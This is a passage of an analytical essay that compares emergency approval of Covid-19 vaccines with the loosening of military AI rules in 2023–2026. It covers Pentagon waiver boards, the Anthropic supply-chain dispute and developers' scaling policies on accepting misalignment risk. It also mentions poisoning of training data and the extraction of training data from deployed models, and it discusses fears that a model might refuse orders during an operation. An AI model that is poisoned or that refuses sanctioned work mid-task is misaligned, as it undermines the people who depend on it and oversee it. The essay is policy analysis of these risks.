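In August 2020 a senior FDA official told Reuters that he would resign if the administration approved a vaccine before it had been shown to be safe and effective (The Business Standard's *Trump says without proof that FDA 'deep state' slowing Covid trials*). Two days later Trump accused the "deep state" at the agency of delaying vaccine trials until after the election on 3 November (CNN, 2020). On 23 August, the eve of the Republican convention, the FDA authorised blood plasma from recovered patients as a treatment. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, badly overstated the benefit at a White House press conference and later apologised.

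Hahn's staff had meanwhile drafted conditions for vaccines that were much stricter than the statute. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority, found that White House officials held up the draft for weeks, objecting in particular to the length of safety monitoring. On 6 October the FDA published the conditions anyway, in briefing papers for a meeting of its advisers. Later that day Trump's chief of staff rang Hahn to say the formal guidance had been approved. Much of this account comes from Hahn, who had reason to present himself as having stood firm, but Trump had publicly called the guidance "a political move" in September.

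FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the formal guidance, asked for:

- an efficacy of at least 50% in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%;
- a median follow-up of at least two months after the final dose;
- well over 3,000 vaccinated people monitored for serious side effects for at least a month after the final dose;
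- generally five or more severe cases in the placebo group, enough to check that the vaccine was not making the disease worse;
- a public meeting of outside advisers before any authorisation.

Immune side effects such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, usually begin within about six weeks of an injection, so two months of follow-up would catch most of them. It would also show whether protection lasted beyond the body's first, short-lived immune response. But because two months was a median, about half the participants had been followed for less time. Krause and Gruber, who both worked on vaccines at the FDA, argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that public confidence would depend on how rigorous these criteria were.

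The guidance was not legally binding, but it worked because the FDA could refuse an application and the leading manufacturers had pledged in September not to apply without phase 3 evidence. The guidance also made authorisation before the election unlikely, as CBS News reported in *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*.

The first two vaccines easily met the efficacy standard. The figures below come from the FDA's announcements and the votes from its advisers, as reported in BioWorld's *Pfizer, Biontech win FDA's first COVID-19 vaccine authorization* and Mezher's (2020) *FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine*.

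| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 11 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |
| People in the safety data | 37,586 | 30,351 |
| Cases, vaccine against placebo | 8 against 162 | 11 against 185 |
| Efficacy | 95% | 94.1% |
| Advisers' vote | 17–4 | 20–0, one abstention |

Pfizer's main analysis, which counted cases from a week after the second dose, included only three severe cases in the placebo group, fewer than the guidance recommended. The company's published results showed nine severe cases in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group from the first dose onward.

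Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November 2020 and applied for US authorisation on 20 November, once the median follow-up had reached two months. This safety requirement delayed the application by about eleven days, while more than 1,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day. The delay probably caused only a small fraction of those deaths, because doses were scarce and protection took a couple of weeks to develop. Britain authorised the same vaccine nine days before the United States because it reviewed the data from the same trial faster.

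### Where the time was saved

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) examined the US federal programme that paid for much of the vaccine effort. By the end of 2020 the government had obligated about $13 billion. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, and in some cases the government bore the cost if the vaccine failed. A failure would have wasted money and doses, but nobody would have received the failed vaccine. The government also used the Defense Production Act to give priority to 18 supply contracts.

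Companies combined or overlapped trial phases, ran some animal studies alongside human trials, and borrowed data from other vaccines made with the same technology. These steps carried some risk for volunteers, who might have received a dose before an animal study revealed a problem. But every company collected safety and antibody data from a small group before starting a large trial. High infection rates also shortened the trials, which end sooner when more participants catch the disease.

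The companies could not buy long-term evidence in the same way. FDA guidance said that authorisation alone was no reason to stop blinded follow-up in a trial. But on 14 December 2020 Pfizer began telling eligible participants which injection they had received and offering the vaccine to those on placebo, according to an FDA statistical review released by the House Oversight Committee (2024). Asking them to stay unprotected during a winter wave would have been hard, but vaccinating them ended any long-term comparison with an unvaccinated group. The FDA still had several months of blinded data when it reviewed the application for a full licence, which it granted on 23 August 2021, about three months after receiving the application (Wollersheim and Schwartz, 2021, *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum*).

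### Russia and China

On 11 August 2020 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered Sputnik V, the first Covid-19 vaccine any country had registered for public use. Its developer, the Gamaleya Institute, had tested it on 76 people, without a placebo group. A government decree from April allowed registration on limited data in an emergency, provided trials continued. Russia's association of clinical trial organisations had asked the health ministry to wait for phase 3, which began only in September. Like the American statute, the decree allowed a fast decision, but the Russian authorities added no stricter condition of their own.

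China started earlier, before any of the vaccines it used had phase 3 trial results. On 25 June 2020 its military approved CanSino's vaccine for its own personnel. In July the government began giving Sinopharm and Sinovac vaccines to medical staff, border officials and other groups under an emergency clause in its vaccine law. In November Sinopharm said nearly a million people had received its vaccines.

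The trials later found that all these vaccines worked to some degree:

| Vaccine | First use outside trials allowed | People in early trials | Efficacy found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanSino | June 2020 | about 600 | 57.5% |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | July 2020 | about 640 | 78.1% |
| Sinovac | July 2020 | about 740 | 50.7% in Brazil, 83.5% in Turkey |
| Sputnik V | August 2020 | 76 | 91.6% |

The trials took place in different countries and counted mild cases differently, so the figures are not a reliable way to rank the vaccines. The Sputnik figure is less certain than the others because outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published data and asked for the underlying records but did not get them. The European Union never authorised the Sputnik vaccine.

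Russia's decision was still a poor one when it was made, even if the vaccine was good. Antibody results from a few dozen volunteers could not show whether a vaccine prevented illness. In 2021 a trial of about 40,000 people found that the German company CureVac's vaccine was only 48% effective, although it used the same basic technology as Pfizer's and Moderna's and also had promising early results. That is below the FDA's floor. A government that had registered the vaccine on early data would have given people a much weaker vaccine than they had reason to expect.

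China also had less to gain from speed. By the summer of 2020 it had almost stopped the virus at home, so its companies had to run their large trials abroad. Under the simple rule, Δq was small for a soldier in a Chinese barracks and larger for a worker about to leave for a country with an epidemic, which made the case for vaccinating such workers early much stronger.

Registering Sputnik V without waiting for the evidence may also have reduced public trust somewhat. In a Levada poll in early 2021, 62% of Russians said they did not want the vaccine. Many Russians distrusted the authorities for other reasons, so the poll cannot show how much of this reluctance was due to the early registration.

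### Harms too rare for a trial

Even if none of the 18,801 people given Pfizer's vaccine in its trial had suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 6,300, using the usual 95% limit of three divided by the number of people. The two harms that mattered most after rollout were either rarer than that or mostly confined to one group.

Some people developed an unusual kind of blood clot, combined with a low platelet count, after receiving vaccines that use a modified adenovirus. By the end of March 2021, British regulators had counted 79 cases and 19 deaths after about 20 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, or about four cases per million doses. At that rate, a trial would need some 750,000 vaccinated people to have a 95% chance of including even one case. Later British counts were several times higher, as doctors learned what to look for.

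Britain restricted AstraZeneca's vaccine by age. The Winton Centre at Cambridge estimated that in a period of low infection, vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties would prevent 0.8 intensive-care admissions over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 cases of serious harm from clots. For people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 cases. Britain offered people under 30 a different vaccine, and soon extended this to those under 40. Denmark, which had other vaccines available and less infection, stopped using AstraZeneca's entirely.

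On 13 April 2021 American regulators recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's adenovirus vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among about 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning, after finding about seven cases per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and about one per million in older women. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another Covid-19 vaccine.

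The second harm was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. It was most common in young men and boys after the second dose. Oster and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2022) counted about 106 reported cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among American males aged 16 and 17. Most of those affected went to hospital and recovered quickly. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, and that autumn Sweden, Denmark and Finland stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to some younger people.

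### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. This needs far fewer people than an ordinary trial, because researchers don't have to wait for infections to happen by chance. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*. They argued that young, healthy volunteers would face a low risk, and that many might have caught the virus anyway.

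A 2020 estimate put the risk of death from infection at about 1 in 10,000 for a 25-year-old, so infecting 100 volunteers of that age would have carried about a 1% chance of a death. Thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day, so getting a vaccine even a few days sooner could have justified that risk by the simple rule. Unlike the ranchers near Trinity, the volunteers would have known about the risk and agreed to it.

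Kahn and colleagues (2020) replied in *PNAS* that challenge trials were unethical for the time being. Doctors had no reliable treatment, the long-term effects of infection were unknown, and results from young adults might not apply to the old people who most needed protection. Preparing a trial safely would also take so long that it might not speed up a vaccine.

The British trial supported the last objection. The government announced £33.6 million in funding in October 2020, but researchers did not infect the first volunteers until March 2021, three months after Britain had begun mass vaccination. They gave a tiny dose of virus to people aged 18 to 29 and did not test a vaccine. Of the 34 volunteers in the main analysis, 18 became infected. None became seriously ill, but most of those infected lost some of their sense of smell, a few of them for months. The results helped research on how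 infection develops, but that is a much weaker reason to infect people than getting a vaccine earlier would have been. A government that wants challenge trials to be an option in the next pandemic needs to settle the rules and prepare the facilities beforehand.

### Why the minimum held

The American case suggests that an emergency rule can speed up decisions and still require a minimum of evidence. The 2004 law had named the officials who could declare an emergency and the body that would judge each product. The FDA then set that minimum for vaccines before it knew which company would succeed or how well its vaccine would work. Officials who wanted an earlier decision had to attack a published standard, which was harder than pressuring a regulator in private.

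The law alone had not been enough, as hydroxychloroquine showed, and the FDA's minimum standard for vaccines depended on a few people willing to publish it against the wishes of the White House. That standard was harder to defend in 2021 than in 2020. In August 2021 the Biden administration announced a plan to offer booster doses to all adults before the FDA had finished its review. Gruber and Krause announced their departure within weeks, reportedly in part over this decision, and in September the agency's advisers voted 16–2 against authorising boosters for everybody over 16. The FDA authorised them for all adults in November without convening the advisers again.

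Vaccines are also unusually well suited to this kind of rule. They harm people one at a time, so a trial can measure most of the risk on volunteers, and doctors can detect much of the rest while most of the population is still unvaccinated. This works less well when the harm is slow to appear, as with the jaundice from the 1942 yellow fever vaccine, which took more than three months. It would not have worked at all for the risk of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere, because the first occurrence would have killed everyone.

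American officials could also halt Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with little harm after six cases of rare blood clots, because two other vaccines were already in wide use. Countries that depended on AstraZeneca's had to weigh each pause against the people who would catch Covid-19 while they waited. A government that depends on a single technology to avoid defeat will find it much harder to stop using it, even if the warning comes in time.

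## How governments have loosened AI rules in the name of war, 2023–2026

American law had allowed emergency authorisation for 16 years when Covid-19 arrived. AI rules are much newer, and officials wrote exceptions for urgent need into several of them from the start. In January 2026 the Pentagon went further and told its staff to weigh the risks of AI as though the country were already at war. By March the Pentagon was in court against a company that had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model.

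### Exceptions already in the rules

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, took its present form in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Three senior officials review most new autonomous weapons, once before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

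M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. High-impact AI means systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing if the safeguard would increase overall risk or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The memo does not apply to national security systems.

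The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves out AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, rather than a finding that military AI is safe. An exception in the Act also lets a national authority permit the use of civilian high-risk systems before the required safety assessment is complete.

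| Rule | What the exception allows | Who signs | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Skipping senior review of an autonomous weapon | Deputy secretary of defense | No fixed date |
| US memo M-25-21 | Skipping a safeguard for high-impact civilian AI | Agency's chief AI officer | No fixed date, but yearly recertification |
| EU AI Act, exclusion | Any exclusively military or national security use | Nobody | Never |
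| EU AI Act, derogation | Using a high-risk system before its assessment, for reasons such as public security | National market surveillance authority | After a limited period, while the assessment continues |
| US Defense Production Act | Putting defence orders ahead of a firm's other customers | President or a delegated department | With the order; Congress must also renew most of the act |

The European derogation is the tightest of these. In urgent cases, the police may start using a system before asking for permission, but if the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

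The president can use the Defense Production Act's priority powers to compel companies without declaring an emergency. The act also protects a firm from liability for damage that results from obeying an order. A company ordered to supply a dangerous system might therefore escape lawsuits, and so have less reason to be careful. It is unsettled whether the government could use the act to make a company remove a safeguard. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a firm may turn down an order for something it does not supply, so the answer would depend largely on whether an AI model without its restrictions is still the same product.

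### The memo of 9 January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out a new AI strategy in a memo, Department of War (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for his department. He called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

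He ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted obstacles removed in areas including testing and certification. The armed forces were to receive the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that schedule would be a primary criterion in future purchases. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to include the words "any lawful use".

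The board's power is much broader than the waiver in Directive 3000.09. Hegseth set no test or end date for waivers and did not require the board to document its reasons, although it may do so anyway. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so under the memo's wording the board might be able to waive it too. The under secretary for research and engineering, who is in charge of the board, is also one of the three officials who review autonomous weapons before development. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on deployment speed and measures of each system's use and effect on missions, but no separate count of errors or accidents.

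It is unclear what Hegseth meant by "alignment". If he used the word as AI researchers do, he was accepting a risk of misalignment. But elsewhere the memo uses "aligned" and "aligns" to mean only that one policy agrees with another, so "imperfect alignment" could mean that offices have not all agreed on a plan. The sentence comes in a passage about how quickly to deploy AI models, which favours the technical meaning. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* also takes the phrase to be about the systems themselves. Even so, Hegseth was probably thinking of models that make mistakes or refuse orders, and there is no sign that he meant a system that escapes human control.

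### The case for speed, and the replies

Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the board, maintains that the department has long used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, 2026). Some evidence supports his view. The Decoder reports that a Navy program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, and that Georgetown University researchers found Chinese military requests for AI to use in target acquisition, cyber defence and unmanned combat vehicles.

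Slow approval also does harm, which is easily missed because nobody investigates ships lost for want of a better tool. Much of the department's AI use is office work, for which long certification would be wasteful. By June 2026, about 1.5 million people a day were using its general AI platform, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025.

In terms of the simple rule, Hegseth claimed that Δq × L exceeds p × D for military AI in general. But both products vary widely between uses. A model that drafts a maintenance schedule can do little harm, while one that picks targets can kill people who have nothing to do with the war. A single judgement for every use is likely to be too strict for scheduling or too lax for targeting.

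The phrase "as if we were at war" also settles L by assumption. In January the premise was partly fictional, although the United States was at war with Iran within two months. Hegseth expected the race to last for the foreseeable future, so his reasoning, like the case for the airborne alert, has no clear point at which it would stop applying.

The 30-day schedule leaves little time to establish how often a model fails. Safety engineers grade critical systems by their chance of failing when needed, and the top grade on the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce allows no more than 1 failure in 10,000. By the statistical rule used for rare vaccine harms, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 a day for 30 days, to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. Computers can run that many tests on questions with known answers, but far fewer on the ambiguous questions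 that come up in a war. Each new model needs a new set of trials. One counterargument is that an old model has known flaws that enemies can exploit, so refusing to update it is also risky.

In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung object that the memo measures success by the rate of adoption rather than reliability, and gives no detailed guidance on the laws of armed conflict. Both are researchers at the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint. They also cite earlier technologies that disappointed. After the 1991 Gulf War, congressional auditors found that coalition aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target they destroyed, although contractors had claimed one bomb per target. This is good evidence that the Pentagon oversells new weapons, which would make Δq smaller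 than the Pentagon claims, but it is weak evidence about p.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

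In late February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline. He said that if the company did not agree, he would end its contract and either label it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was labeling the company a supply-chain risk.

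Congress had designed this label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. In March Hegseth formally applied it under two laws. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* calls this step unprecedented. Challenges to the two designations went to different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
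|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked one designation and the government-wide ban |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued |
| August | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 |

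In the April ruling, the judges openly relied on a war in siding with the government. They found that a limited financial loss to one company mattered less than the prospect of courts managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". They were deciding only whether to suspend the label until a court ruled on whether it was lawful.

The September majority found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. As The Straits Times reports it, the majority deferred to the secretary's judgement about what might go wrong in military operations. Its reasoning does not depend on an ongoing conflict, so it would also apply in peacetime,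 which makes it the more important precedent.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as not covering a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin had found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

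Hegseth feared that Claude would refuse to work in the middle of an operation, while Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Nuclear engineers faced both problems at once under their always/never rule, and addressed them with tests and switches. Neither court had to decide how often Claude would fail in either way.

It is reasonable for a military to reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and a government that wants no restrictions can buy elsewhere. But the label went further than cancelling a contract would, by also barring defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars. Other suppliers will have noticed the consequences of refusing. At Oak Ridge in 1944, by contrast, Los Alamos got the army to change dangerous storage practices by refusing to take responsibility for the plant.

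A company's refusal also achieves less when a rival is ready to take its place. Shortly after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted similar limits but relied on contract terms and technical safeguards to enforce them. The military reportedly still used Claude for target analysis and strike planning against Iran.

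After the September ruling, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' defence work. Judge Lin's order still blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company said it was considering seeking further review, including by the full appeals court.

### The president's memorandum and the Navy's war council

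On 5 June 2026, while both cases were in progress, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governance first to adoption first. The old memorandum's accompanying guidance had prohibited some uses, including removing humans from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear limit did not depend on the memorandum alone, because Congress had adopted a policy in 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in such decisions.

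The new text is stricter than Hegseth's about how AI should behave. Agencies must test all the AI they adopt, and it must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. The memorandum does not repeat the claim that speed outweighs alignment. But it also calls for making the most advanced models available "without delay", and it does not specify what should happen if a model cannot pass the tests in time.

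Several provisions seem to respond to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must prevent companies from disabling AI systems the military depends on, or from materially changing them without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible for a weapon in use, since a supplier should not be able to switch it off in battle, but it also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault needs official approval before making a material correction.

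As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can waive this requirement for a company for up to a year, and the agency's head must personally report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The waiver has the signature, deadline and record that the Barrier Removal Board's waivers lack, but it suspends a ban on dealing with an uncooperative supplier rather than a safety rule.

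Trump also gave Hegseth until early September to update Directive 3000.09. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a more modest revision, since people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was exposing Americans to harm, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

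The Navy published its own strategy on 14 July. Like Hegseth's memo, it treats delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The Decoder reports plans to run language models and AI agents on warships, including when communications are cut off. *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (U.S. Navy, 2026) lists among the strategy's aims to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". This reverses the Pentagon's older practice of sending the highest risks to the most senior officials. A junior officer may know the equipment better than an admiral, but is less able to judge how a mistake would affect relations with another country.

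The strategy also creates an "AI War Council", due by the end of December 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), one of its tasks is to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment. Deciding this in advance could help, because officials can think more clearly before a crisis. The American vaccine rules worked partly for this reason, but they also included a published minimum standard of evidence. The council will be a useful safeguard only if it also decides which rules stay in force during a war and when the lapsed rules return.

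The department has not loosened every rule. Since 8 September, developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions (see MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). In a memo on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a new anti-drone system. The memo allows time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk (see ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). This is better designed than the January order, because a test comes first and the approval expires. Still, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. ExecutiveGov's summary mentions no such duty for approvals, so an official in doubt has a reason to approve.

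### A false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that a language model had produced false intelligence about a Chinese ship the previous spring, and that US forces had prepared to intercept the ship because of it. An interception could have led to shooting between two nuclear powers. The model could have made this error without having any aim of its own, so the case is better evidence of unreliability than of misalignment in the strict sense.

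People produce false intelligence too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. One incident isn't enough to tell whether language models are worse than human analysts, but a model can produce reports far faster than people can check them. When real threats are rare, even a small error rate is serious.

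Suppose a model reviews 10,000 ship movements a month, of which five are hostile. It detects four of the five and wrongly flags one harmless movement in 1,000. Commanders would receive about 14 warnings, of which ten would be false. If testing cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000, only one warning in five would be false. The checks that Hegseth called blockers are a way to find out which false-alarm rate a ship's model has.

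Khlaaf and Myers West argue, partly from errors of this kind, that lower safety standards weaken security, and that a country does not become stronger by giving up some safety. They say an unreliable system makes its owner weaker because it fails when needed, helps an enemy find a way in, or leads to attacks on the wrong targets. In the simple rule, the accident risk would then appear on both sides, since a system that fails often also has a smaller Δq, which could be negative.

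They give two main reasons. The first is that errors accumulate when one system feeds another. Suppose models transcribe an intercepted call, translate it, identify the speaker, locate him and estimate how many civilians are nearby. If each step is right 95% of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, the chain is right only 77% of the time. They cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used such tools even though the models were known to perform poorly in Arabic.

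Commercial models also give adversaries more ways to attack. Developers train them on material from the open internet, which an adversary can poison, and researchers have extracted training data and parts of a model from systems in public use. A military that relies on the same models as the public inherits these weaknesses. Khlaaf and Myers West think ordinary military safety engineering would have exposed the danger. They compare using a general AI benchmark to certifying an aircraft without knowing its type.

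Their argument is persuasive about targeting, where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, but weaker as a general claim. They do not estimate how often military AI fails or compare those failures with the delay that full certification would cause. They wrote in 2025, so some of the models they discuss are out of date. They also consider the race with China largely unsubstantiated. Someone who thinks the race is real can accept every fault they describe and still prefer a flawed system now to a good one in five years, but would need evidence that the flawed system helps, which the missing tests would have provided.

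### Emergency powers as a brake

Emergency powers can also slow AI down. In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies and used it to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Two months later he issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required American developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to tell the government about their security measures and safety tests. Trump revoked the reporting order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, without needing a vote in Congress.

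The act also allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. On a broad reading, he could use it to direct computing power away from a training run he considered dangerous. No president has used it this way, and a company would probably sue if one did. The Washington court deferred to Hegseth, so the government might have a fair chance of winning.

The Decoder reports that the US government at first stopped Anthropic from publicly launching its Fable 5 model because it regards models this skilled at hacking as strategic assets. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360, thought the purpose was to reserve the ability for the United States. Zhou has his own commercial and national interests, but restricting public access does not stop the government from using a model itself. Such a restriction protects people from misuse by outsiders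 much better than from a fault in the government's own systems.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic signed four days after it lost in the appeals court. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

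The companies had adopted their own safety policies before the accord, and some had paused work in the summer. Outside auditors could be valuable because they would be among the few people who could examine a model without depending on its success. But auditors can only report, and the accord gives nobody the power to stop a project, so a company that wanted to depart from its promise in a war would not need a waiver.

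## Whether AI developers would accept misalignment risk in an emergency

The White House accord left each company to decide when its own AI project had become too dangerous. If a government that feared defeat funded or compelled a developer, would the developer train or deploy a system whose misalignment risk it would otherwise refuse to accept?

There is no known case of an AI developer accepting misalignment risk in an emergency. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use an existing model, but Anthropic did not claim that training or deploying that model was too dangerous. A case would need a limit the developer had set beforehand, a system that exceeded it, pressure from a government in an emergency, and a decision to go ahead. Secrecy could hide most of this for years, so the evidence is indirect.

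A government may not need to persuade a reluctant developer, because it can look for one that is already willing. If five companies could build a system and each had an independent 30% chance of agreeing to run the risk, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would agree. The Pentagon found another supplier soon after Anthropic turned down its terms.

### Company promises about emergencies and rivals

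Anthropic made the strictest early promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023). It committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would measure a model's danger against what people could already do with tools such as search engines and textbooks, but not with other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

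The same policy had an exception for a "situation of extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a situation in which a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly "to the extent possible".

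This test resembles Walzer's supreme emergency, and an ordinary military defeat would not meet it. The conditions attached to the test are weaker than the test itself, because the officials Anthropic would consult might be the ones pressing the company to hurry, and they could also restrict what it published.

By May 2025 Anthropic had changed its position on rivals. It wrote in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate.

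Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also interprets the change to mean that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

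An appendix sets out which actions by competitors will still lead Anthropic to delay. Both promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate Anthropic's AI research or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
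- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.

Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. A government that fears losing an AI race will usually think it has such a rival. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice to its managers at the time. Anthropic has dropped the emergency exception of 2023, but this hardly makes the policy stricter, because the company has also dropped the unconditional promise that the exception qualified. Anthropic (2026) lists two later updates, whose summaries do not mention the commitments about competitors.

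Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks it does no good for responsible developers to slow down alone, and he points out that the idea of such a policy included an exception from the start. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggested that a company might continue if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe either.

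Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that a risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The outcome in the grey zone depends on who has to prove their case. A cautious company can insist on proof of safety, but a government that fears defeat will probably ask for proof of danger, which nobody will have.

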